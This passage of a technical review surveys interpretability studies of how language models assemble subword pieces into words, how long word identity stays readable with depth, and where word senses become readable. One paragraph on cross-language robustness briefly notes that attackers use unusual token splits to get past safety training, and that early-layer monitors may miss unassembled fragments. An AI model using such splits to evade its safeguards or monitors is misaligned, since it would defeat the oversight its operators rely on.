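The e's are token embeddings, and W combines a head's query and key matrices. In one head, the token with the highest affinity for the piece "tarian" was "Liber". In another, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" had high affinity for "Jackson". The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. The first layer therefore tends to attend to nearby tokens that are likely to form a word or a person's name with the current one.

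### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, but the number of layers added by each extra piece soon shrinks. Busigin and Pinter cut words into two to six pieces, made pairs that differ only in the first piece, and copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last piece from the successful run to the failed one. In Llama-2-7B, this closed 80% of the gap between the runs by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

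The middle pieces help by passing information along. In five-piece words, each middle piece matters for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step towards the end of the word. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 21%. This was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting them one by one, so the positions can partly compensate for each other.

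Attention and MLPs each played the same role in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. The table gives the number of layers completed when the patch first closes 80% of the gap.

| Model (layers) | Position encoding | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (28) | rotary | 2 (7%) | 6 (21%) |
| Llama-2-7B (32) | rotary | 3 (9%) | 6 (19%) |
| Gemma 2 2B (26) | rotary | 3 (12%) | 6 (23%) |
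| Pythia 6.9B (32) | rotary | 4 (13%) | 7 (22%) |
| Pythia 410M (24) | rotary | 4 (17%) | 7 (29%) |
| Pythia 1B (16) | rotary | 4 (25%) | 7 (44%) |
| BLOOM 7B1 (30) | ALiBi | 6 (20%) | 18 (60%) |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | learned absolute | 8 (17%) | 18 (38%) |
| GPT-2 Large (36) | learned absolute | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (24) | learned absolute | 6 (25%) | 12 (50%) |
| OPT 1.3B (24) | learned absolute | 8 (33%) | 12 (50%) |
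| OPT 6.7B (32) | learned absolute | 11 (34%) | 15 (47%) |

Busigin and Pinter summarise these results by saying that models assemble tokens into words in the first 6–30% of layers, which is one to five layers for rotary models and five to ten for models with learned absolute positions. They number layers from 0, while the table counts from 1, so its counts are one higher and the range for two-piece words becomes 7% to 34%. Four-piece words go well beyond this range, up to 60% of layers in BLOOM.

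The groups differ in how attention gets information about word order. Learned absolute positions enter only once, as part of the starting vector. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score, and the penalty grows with the distance between tokens. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with direct access to distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while models with learned absolute positions first have to work out which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation.

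Comparing GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus, gives this explanation some support. GPT-J, with rotary encoding, needs two layers and GPT-Neo needs six. GPT-J is also more than four times larger, but size seems an unlikely cause, since the three Pythia models need the same number of layers despite a sixteenfold range in size. The GPT-2 results are harder to explain this way. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's learned positions already favour nearby tokens in the first layer. Yet in the two larger GPT-2 models, copying the entire vector after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap, so attending to the right token is evidently not enough.

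This pattern is less clear when depth is measured as a percentage of the network's layers. Pythia 410M and GPT-2 XL both assemble two-piece words by 17% of depth, but Pythia 410M takes four layers and GPT-2 XL takes eight. The Pythia models have 16, 24 and 32 layers and all need four, so the percentage falls as the network gets deeper. The two OPT models instead stay at about a third of depth. For Pythia and GPT-2, at least, the number of layers is a better measure of detokenization than the fraction of the network.

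### Earlier accounts: an inner lexicon and the erasure of tokens

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They showed that Llama-2-7B distinguishes real words from invented ones made by shuffling tokens. A simple classifier on a word's last token was near chance in the first few layers and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

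Kaplan and colleagues then tried to read out the word itself. For single-token words that they had split by hand, they looked for the embedding closest to the vector at the last piece, and at layer 15 it was the right word in over 80% of cases. Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding to match, so they inserted the vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

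Layer 15 is much later than the layer 2 that Busigin and Pinter report for the same model, but the two methods have different criteria. A patch succeeds once the vector contains enough for the remaining layers to finish the word, while matching against embeddings requires the vector to resemble the word's own embedding, which can happen much later. The 2024 experiment on naturally split words complements canonicity, which needs a single-token version of the word and so can't be computed for rare words and most names.

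In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a position and the tokens around it. At the last token of a word or name, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, both "Star" and "Wars" would become hard for the probes to identify. Other positions showed no such sudden drop. Feucht and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign that the model had combined the tokens into a single unit. However, when they used it to extract a list of the model's words, they found under 2% of the multi-token words in their texts, so the drop is a poor detector for any individual word.

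This fits with the later patching results if the signal from the first piece arrives in the opening layers and the model then transforms it. The model as a whole also keeps the pieces, which have their own positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found one set of attention heads that copies text token by token and another that attends to the ends of multi-token words and copies their meaning. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

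### Retrieval from memory or continuous composition

In all the accounts, attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then produce the word, but the accounts differ on how the MLPs do this. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval. They could often read the full word from an MLP's output a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. They also split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which amounted to about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random outputs had little effect.

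Busigin and Pinter conclude that the layer 1 MLP composes the word through a continuous transformation, rather than retrieving it with a lookup that either finds an entry or doesn't. When they multiplied the MLP's output by a factor α between 0 and 4, canonicity rose from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined, without any jump.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The factor acts on the MLP's output m after the MLP has computed it, so the stream becomes

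h + αm

and its direction changes smoothly with α wherever m came from. A vector fetched whole from memory could give the same kind of curve. A more telling test would vary the MLP's input, moving gradually from the signal for "err" to the signal for "po", to see whether the output changes gradually or switches.

The positions are also closer than the words "retrieval" and "composition" imply. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because several vectors combine to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. Some storage seems unavoidable, as Feucht and colleagues (2024) argued, because no general rule could derive "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that words form in steps. When "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the middle piece in the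 first layer and "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth layer. They found such partial words in several languages and concluded that the lexicon is built up from parts, although "Lay" could be an entry of its own.

The answer may also differ between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) split 3,432 words in two, ran the halves separately through six models, and added the two vectors for each word. They then tested whether a single rotation, learned from other words, would map each sum to the right whole word. This worked well at all layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked moderately at the embedding layer but hardly at all in later layers, unless the model had processed both halves together. They suggest that the Llama models use non-linear composition or memorisation. The test shows how regular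 the relation between parts and whole words is, but not how the models compute it.

### When assembly fails

Later layers depend on earlier layers assembling tokens into words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions letter by letter. On easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. Gemma recovered most of the original tokens early, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same token in the first five layers left fewer of the original tokens readable from the models' vectors. Erasing the direction associated with each recovered token reduced accuracy substantially when the erasure began in early layers,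 but hardly at all when it began late, presumably because the model had already used the words by then.

A simple probe can predict failure before the rest of the network has run. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and computed the direction between their average vectors at the layer where the patch closes 80% of the gap:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

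A new vector's score is its projection onto d. AUROC is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5. After three layers of Llama-2-7B, AUROC was 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences, but it worked less well in deeper layers, where the last piece of a word carried more information from the surrounding text.

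Leaving out the middle three-fifths of the splits makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Part of the signal may also be lexical. In the examples of failure that Busigin and Pinter print, the last piece is often a single letter, as in advance|d and show|n. Their training and test data shared no whole words but could share last pieces. Lexical signal can't be the full explanation, since the probe's accuracy rises over the first layers as the model assembles the word.

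These canonicity results all concern English, the language that tokenizers suit best. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, gave three models randomly split text in 27 languages. Scores dropped by an average of 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B, with larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They also cite earlier work in English in which attackers chose unusual splits of a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. A monitor that reads the first layers during such an attack may receive fragments that the model has not yet assembled into the words the monitor was trained to recognise.

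## How deep into the network does a word's identity stay readable?

After the first layers have assembled a word, the remaining layers keep adding information to its vector. For "bank", they might add information about loans, grammar and the likely next token, which may make it harder to identify the word with a probe.

Li and Subramani have made the broadest measurements of how deep a word's identity stays readable, covering 25 models and six languages. Their study can look like two papers because "inflectional morphology" in the title of the 2025 preprint became "inflectional features" in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026. The later version also revises a conclusion about non-linear encoding.

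### Lemmas and inflections in 25 models

Li and Subramani used annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, they trained one probe to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The English data contain 54,816 words with 7,848 lemmas but only eight inflections, so predicting the lemma is much harder.

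Inflection stays readable throughout the network. In all 20 models tested on English, linear probes scored between 0.90 and 0.98 at each of the five depths reported. Accuracy rose between the embedding layer and 25% of depth in every model, probably because context settles cases like "cut", which can be present or past.

Lemmas become harder to read. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for nine of the models.

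| Model | Training tokens | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 12.6 billion | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 32 billion | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8 billion | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| mT5 Base | 1 trillion | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
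| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In all 20 English models, a word's identity can be read less accurately at the end of the network than at the start. Accuracy falls at every step in ten of them, but in the other ten it rises again between 50% and 75% of depth. Li and Subramani summarise this as a steady weakening with depth, which fits only the first ten.

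The control task for inflection, which a probe can solve only by recognising the word, shows the same split. The score on this task is accuracy minus selectivity. Gemma 2 2B scores 0.81, 0.51, 0.40, 0.51 and 0.44 at the five depths, while BERT Base falls steadily from 0.59 to 0.34. The ten models that improve on lemmas between 50% and 75% depth also improve on this task, so the recovery isn't an artifact of sorting words into thousands of classes.

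All ten models that recover had at least two trillion tokens of training data, and all ten that fade steadily had one trillion or fewer. The amount of training data may explain the difference, but design could too, because the ten that recover come from only four families (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5) with similar designs. Training does affect how readable lemmas are, since lemma accuracy was higher early in OLMo 2 7B's training than in the finished model.

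### When the word starts in pieces

In some models, the word is easier to read a quarter of the way through the network than at the embedding layer. For Qwen2.5 7B in Russian, lemma accuracy rises from 0.32 at the embedding layer to 0.96 at 25% depth, then falls to 0.70 by the last layer. French, German and Turkish start at about 0.5 and also peak at 25%.

The tokenizer explains this, because at 0% the vector at the last piece of a split word represents only that piece, which may be a common ending. The lemma becomes readable after the early layers combine the pieces. A Russian-only model from the Goldfish family, whose tokenizer presumably keeps more Russian words whole, starts at 0.90 and declines. Since the tables give only five depths, the real peak in Qwen2.5 could lie anywhere between 0% and 50%.

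Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a multi-token word, the token's identity becomes harder to read early in the network. This happens in the same layers where the representation of the whole word forms, so the word's identity can become easier to read at that position while the token's identity fades.

### Hidden from linear probes, or gone?

When a linear probe's accuracy falls with depth, the word's identity may be lost or may only have changed form. A non-linear probe can help distinguish the two. At half depth in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identifies 61% of English lemmas, while a small MLP, which is non-linear, identifies 90%. For BERT Base, the figures are 67% and 81%. The 2025 version of the study concluded from gaps like these that deeper layers store lexical identity in an increasingly non-linear form.

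The published version measures the gap by selectivity instead of accuracy:

gap = selectivity of the MLP probe − selectivity of the linear probe

By this definition, the gap for lemmas is mostly near zero or negative, with Turkish as the main exception. Li and Subramani now attribute much of the MLP's extra accuracy to memorisation.

That is a weak reason to discount the MLP here, because recognising words also helps a probe on the control task. If the MLP does better on both the real and the random labels, the vector still distinguishes the words, but in a form the linear probe can't use. So the 90% for Qwen2.5 1.5B is fair evidence that the lemma is still readable at half depth. In Pythia 6.9B at the same depth, though, the linear probe does better than the MLP, at 87% against 82%.

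Li and Subramani also probed the output of attention alone, averaged over all the heads in a layer. In both BERT-style and causal models, probes predicted the lemma less accurately from this output than from the residual stream. This fits the transformer's additive design, in which attention adds information from other positions to a residual stream that already carries the word. Averaging over heads may exaggerate the difference, since it can obscure a word that one or two heads carry clearly.

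### The mid-depth low in token identity

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured identity differently. Subramani is also one of the paper's authors. Their probe predicts the exact token at each position, whether that token is a word, a piece of a word or a comma. It first transforms the residual-stream vector h(l):

z = W h(l) + b

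It then compares the result with every row of the model's own embedding table:

score of token v = cos(z, e_v)

Here e_v is the embedding of token v, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. W starts as the identity matrix, so the probe works at the embedding layer before any training, where each vector exactly matches its token's embedding. Deeper in the network, W and b have to learn a single correction that maps all tokens' vectors back to their embeddings. Li and Subramani's linear probe instead learns separate weights for each lemma, which makes rare words hard for it to identify.

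Rizwan and colleagues trained this probe on Wikipedia text at many layers of Llama 3.2 models, Gemma 3 models, and two models adapted for text search and comparison. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to a low at roughly 40–60% of depth, then partly recovered before dropping again near the output. They conclude that word identity does not give way smoothly to meaning.

The two studies' data agree well, although this conclusion seems to contradict Li and Subramani's summary. Their figures rise after half depth in some families, including Llama and Gemma. The steady decline comes mainly from older or smaller models, which Rizwan and colleagues did not test.

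Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the network exchanges words for meaning, in which case semantic scores should improve as word identity fades. They averaged each layer's vectors over a text and used the result for standard tasks, such as classifying customer queries or finding related documents. Scores rose in the early layers, dipped in roughly the same middle region as word identity and then recovered, with the best results usually in the last few layers. A probe for word senses in Gemma 3 12B showed a similar dip, but reranking and clustering did not. In these models, mid-depth is often a poor place to read either the word or the meaning of the text, at least with simple methods. The researchers relate the dip to a compression of the representations, but a similar dip appeared in a model without that compression, so the cause is still unclear.

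### Why identity is easiest to read early

The studies agree about the first layers because the starting vector of a whole-word token contains little besides its identity. Every later layer adds information that a probe has to separate from that identity. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates the token's own part of the vector from the part that context contributes in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The token's part has a constant length of about 3.1, while the context part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23.

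The two parts also point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If this average holds at layer 23, context adds

9.7 × (−0.35) ≈ −3.4

along the direction of the token's embedding, which is about enough to cancel the original 3.1. The paper suggests that context actively overwrites the token. The calculation is rough, and it concerns only one direction. Earlier layers may have copied the word's identity into others, and Li and Subramani's probes can still identify more than half the lemmas at the top of the other GPT-2 models.

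Identity may also be hard to read because different tokens end up with similar vectors. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) compared sentences that differed in a single token, such as "their" and "there" or 1847 and 1851. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the vectors for such a pair stayed very close until the last few layers. They argue that the model cannot recover a distinction once the middle layers erase it.

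Their own result is evidence against that. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so if the vectors were exactly the same at some layer, every later layer would produce the same output for both. The vectors separate again near the top, so the difference must have been there all along but been too small for most methods to detect.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a general version of this point for causal transformers. For any two different prompts s and s′, the final vectors r at their last tokens differ with probability one:

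s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. Some choice of weights separates the prompts, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights almost surely fall outside that small set, and gradient descent doesn't lead into it.

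They also turned the result into a method for recovering the text. Given the vectors at every position in one layer, the method tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each, keeps the one whose vector matches, and then moves on to the next token. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. On longer prompts, the search took only slightly longer at deeper layers.

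A low probe score at mid-depth therefore means that a word's identity is hard to read, even though the information is still there. The search succeeds because it uses the whole model and reconstructs the exact context as it goes. A linear probe has to use one fixed set of weights for "bank" in every sentence, which becomes harder as the vectors depend more on the sentence.

The model's training task may also affect whether a word's identity becomes easier to read again in later layers. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimated how much information a vector carries about its input token. In a left-to-right language model, this decreased with depth. In a model trained to fill in hidden words, as BERT is, it decreased and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at the vector's own position. Newer results don't fit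 this explanation well. Li and Subramani found no such recovery of lemmas in BERT, and most of the models that did show it are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't obviously require identifying the current one.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words make whole sentences look alike to the model. Each item in their test has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that reuses most of the anchor's words but means something else. One example is:

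- Anchor: A motorcycle is parked inside of a building.
- Paraphrase: The building contains the parked motorcycle.
- Distractor: A motorcycle is parked outside of a building.

At each layer, they represent a sentence either by the average of its token vectors or by the vector of its last token, and scale the result to length 1. The distance D between two sentences then depends only on their cosine similarity:

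D² = 2 − 2cos

The layer succeeds on an item if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

D(anchor, paraphrase) < min{D(anchor, distractor), D(paraphrase, distractor)}

If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time.

At the embedding layer, the motorcycle example is almost bound to fail. If the tokenizer keeps every word whole, the anchor and the distractor are both averages of eight embeddings, seven of which are the same. Before scaling, and ignoring any position vectors, they differ by only

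(e_inside − e_outside) / 8

"Inside" and "outside" probably also have similar embeddings, which makes the difference even smaller. The paraphrase shares only three of its six words with the anchor. To pass, later layers have to represent the anchor as closer to the paraphrase than to the sentence with one changed word.

Rizwan and colleagues tested whether models separate paraphrases from distractors with similar wording, using one set of 4,752 items and another of 125,000 comparisons built from factual prompts. In the second set, for example, "Justin Fleming was originally from" is paired with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". With vectors averaged across tokens, success often dipped around mid-depth, then recovered and levelled off in the upper layers. With last-token vectors, success stayed flat or improved slowly through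 the middle layers, and the models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers. Instruction-tuned models matched their base versions up to about half depth and improved faster after that.

Failures on items like the motorcycle one remained common even near the top of the network. The two models adapted for comparing texts were almost perfect on the factual prompts, where the distractor names a different person, but did much worse when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as "inside" to "outside".

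### How shared words can dominate when identity is hard to decode

Distractors interfere most around mid-depth, in the same layers where the token-identity probe does worst. Shared words can still affect similarity there because similarity requires only that two nearly identical sentences have nearly identical vectors, whatever form those vectors take. The probe has a harder task, since it must pick one token out of a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand, using weights that work in every context.

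Similarly, if someone encrypts two almost identical messages using the same letter-substitution key, an outsider can't read either message but can easily see that they nearly match. The layers of a network also apply the same computation to both sentences, so a difference of one word in eight may stay small for many layers, even if no linear probe can recover the other seven words.

The word itself also accounts for a large share of the vector. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides the variation among token vectors into a part that depends on the word and a part specific to its context. The word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation and the context for 56% to 72%. The anchor and the distractor share nearly all their words, and for most of those words they also share much of the context. The paraphrase shares less of both with the anchor.

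The effect also affects tools that use these vectors. BERTScore grades summaries by comparing their token vectors with those of another text. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues used a language model to write a passage that reused the article's words but was unrelated to its content. BERTScore rated this passage at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model would generate the summary, made the same mistake in 20%.

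Editing a fact in a model can also change its predictions on other prompts that share words with the edited one. After making 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B, Rizwan and colleagues tested prompts about facts that should have stayed the same. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like an edited one and 49.3% of prompts that asked for the same facts in different words. Both rates are high, so the edits did a lot of general damage, and shared wording added about seven percentage points.

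## At what depth does a word's sense in its sentence become readable?

A vector can identify the word "bank" without showing whether it means a lender or a riverside. A left-to-right model can't use text that follows the word, so an experiment on word senses has to put the clue before the word or get it to the word's position some other way.

### Showing Llama 2 the sentence twice

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tried several ways of reading a word's sense from a 32-layer Llama 2. They used the Word-in-Context test, where the task is to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing scores 50% and people score about 80%. At each layer, the researchers took the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors and answered "same" if it exceeded a threshold. They set the thresholds on 638 sentence pairs and tested on 1,400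 others.

The simplest version gives the model each sentence once. The second gives it the sentence twice in a row and takes the vector from the word's second occurrence, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The third quotes the sentence in a prompt for the word's meaning "in one word" and takes the vector at the final colon. The table gives the best accuracy and the layer that reached it, with and without a standardisation step that removes what all the vectors have in common.

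| Model and input | Standardised | Not standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence once | 63.6%, layer 11 (34%) | 60.9%, layer 6 (19%) |
| Llama 2, sentence twice | 68.1%, layer 8 (25%) | 64.5%, layer 9 (28%) |
| Llama 2, prompt | 72.7%, layer 21 (66%) | 71.1%, layer 28 (88%) |
| BERT Large, sentence once | 71.0%, layer 22 (92%) | 67.8%, layer 23 (96%) |

Repeating the sentence added 4.5 points, so missing context had been lowering the score. Verbs gained the most, rising from 58.7% to 65.6%. About a fifth of them come first in their sentence and so have no preceding context.

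At the word itself, accuracy in Llama 2 rises through the lower layers, peaks in the first third of the network and then declines, though it stays above chance to the top. The exact peak is less certain, because standardising moves it from layer 6 to layer 11 for single sentences and from layer 9 to layer 8 for repeated ones. With 1,400 test pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so sampling error could easily change which of two neighbouring layers scores higher.

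The curve differs at other positions. At the colon, where the model is about to name the meaning, accuracy keeps rising deep into the network. It also rises with depth at the token just before the repeated word, where the model is about to predict that word. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's lower layers handle the meaning of the current word and its higher layers handle prediction. Their data support the narrower claim that a word's sense can be easiest to read a quarter of the way through the network at one position and two-thirds of the way through at another, and this claim matters more for choosing a layer.

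### Comparing occurrences that share a sense

Two vectors for "bank" can differ because the senses differ, or just because the sentences do. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, separate the two by also comparing sentences in which the sense is the same. They had language models write ten sentences for each of a homonym's two senses, and linguists checked the results. For any two occurrences, they converted the angle between the vectors into a similarity:

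AngSim = 90° − angle between the vectors

They subtracted the average similarity of random words from the same sentences, and then took the difference between the two kinds of pair:

D-score = adjusted AngSim (same sense) − adjusted AngSim (different senses)

A D-score of 15 means that, after the correction, occurrences sharing a sense are 15 degrees closer together than occurrences that don't.

Across 21 models, Ma and colleagues found no single depth that was always best. For English, the score peaked at 50% of depth in DeBERTa-v3 Large, 62.5% in BERT Large and 87.5% in RoBERTa Large, all bidirectional models. GPT-2 Medium peaked at 71% and GPT-2 XL at the last layer. In the Llama 3 models, scores climbed quickly to a maximum in the lowest third of the network, fell in the middle layers and recovered slightly later on. Qwen2.5 models peaked in the lower to middle layers. The best depth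 also varied with language. For Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B peaked in the top third, though its scores had a long plateau.

DeBERTa-v3 Large, which has 434 million parameters, had the highest score, 25.3, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.9. Some of that gap probably comes from sentences in which the clue to a word's sense follows the word, where only a bidirectional model can use it.

The largest separation isn't always the most accurate, either. People regard "lamb" the animal and "lamb" the meat as related, so a representation that pushed them as far apart as the two meanings of "bank" would not match those judgments. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) measures this by regressing human ratings of relatedness on the cosine distance between the word's vectors at each layer, with R² showing how well the distances track the ratings. No model in the study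 matched the ratings better than human annotators matched each other.

### Vectors draw together while predictions diverge

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three left-to-right models. Their material included unrelated meanings, such as the two of "bank", and related ones, such as "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device. At every layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in two sentences. They also applied the logit lens, which passes an intermediate vector through the model's output layer to see which next tokens it favours, and compared the two resulting distributions P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

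D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The distance rose towards the middle layers and then fell, while the divergence between predictions kept growing. In GPT-2 Small, the average divergence was 2.1 in the early layers, 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

This can happen because cosine distance counts every direction equally, while the output layer depends heavily on a few. Softmax also exponentiates differences in score, so a small angle between two vectors can produce entirely different predictions. Scott and colleagues warn that search tools comparing late-layer vectors by cosine may miss distinctions that still affect the model's predictions.

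They then swapped the word's vector between the two sentences at one layer (activation patching) and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. The figures below are for words with unrelated meanings.

| Model (layers) | Distance: early / middle / late | Match after swap: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12) | 0.07 / 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.78 / 0.97 |
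| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 0.48 / 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.76 / 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 0.38 / 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.68 / 0.95 |

The match figures average the two directions of the swap. Distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models. Counting from 0, the "middle" layers start at layer 4 in GPT-2, layer 7 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. Scott and colleagues chose these boundaries after looking at the curves. Llama's middle group begins at about a quarter of the model's depth, which makes its peak easier to reconcile with the peak that Ma and colleagues found at a low layer in the same family.

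The late-layer matches are less impressive than they look. If the experiment measures predictions at the position of the swap, a late swap is almost guaranteed to produce a match, because the last vector at that position determines the prediction. The high figures suggest that it does measure them there, since a late swap would have few or no layers left to affect other positions. The early and middle figures are more informative. The screened pairs already had a match of up to 0.4 before any swap, so the early figures show that swapping an early vector barely changes the predictions. By the middle layers, the vector contains most of what distinguishes the two contexts.

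That distinguishing information may not be the word's sense. One example contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with a sentence about going to the bank to deposit money. At "bank" in the first sentence, the model has processed only "The" before it, so the distance there can't reflect a riverside meaning. Scott and colleagues ran a control in Llama, comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and in "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, at 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the three groups of layers. This rules out word order as the explanation. But the control sentences use the same words, while the bank sentences share few, so it leaves open how much of the distance comes from topic or grammar. For this reason, the D-score is the better measure of sense.

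A last experiment set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured how much of the distance between the two sentences survived in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing the stream in the first half of the network removed nearly all of the distance, while zeroing it at a late layer removed only about a tenth. Qwen showed a similar drop at around layer 30. In Llama, zeroing the stream at any layer removed only 4% to 14% of the distance, but 95% or more of the divergence between predictions. Zeroing the stream removes the word, its grammar and everything else along with the sense, so these losses don't show which layers compute the word's sense.

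### How much of the similarity comes from the word alone

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, put word form and meaning on one scale. They took 407 ambiguous words from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word, and compared occurrences in four kinds of pair. Writing S for the average cosine similarity:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
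|---|---|---|
| Same word | S₁ ("bank" and "bank", both lenders) | S₂ ("bank" the lender, "bank" the riverside) |
| Different word | S₃ (two synonyms) | S₄ (two unrelated words) |

The lexical contribution ratio is then

R_lex = (S₂ − S₃) / (S₁ − S₄)

The ratio R_lex is positive when sharing a word makes two vectors more similar than sharing a meaning does, and it is 1 when meaning contributes nothing to their similarity. In Llama-2-70B, S₂ averages 0.117 across layers and S₃ averages 0.076. The difference of 0.041 is 45% of the full range, so R_lex is 0.45.

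The measurements come from the hidden units of each layer's MLP, so they describe what the layer computes and only indirectly what the residual stream holds. The values below are for the two largest models with layer-by-layer figures, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (40 layers) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
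| Pythia-12B (36 layers) | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

An unchanged word has the same raw embedding in every sentence, so S₁ and S₂ are equal. But synonyms have somewhat more similar embeddings than unrelated words do, so the ratio for Llama-2-13B's raw embeddings is 0.82 rather than 1.

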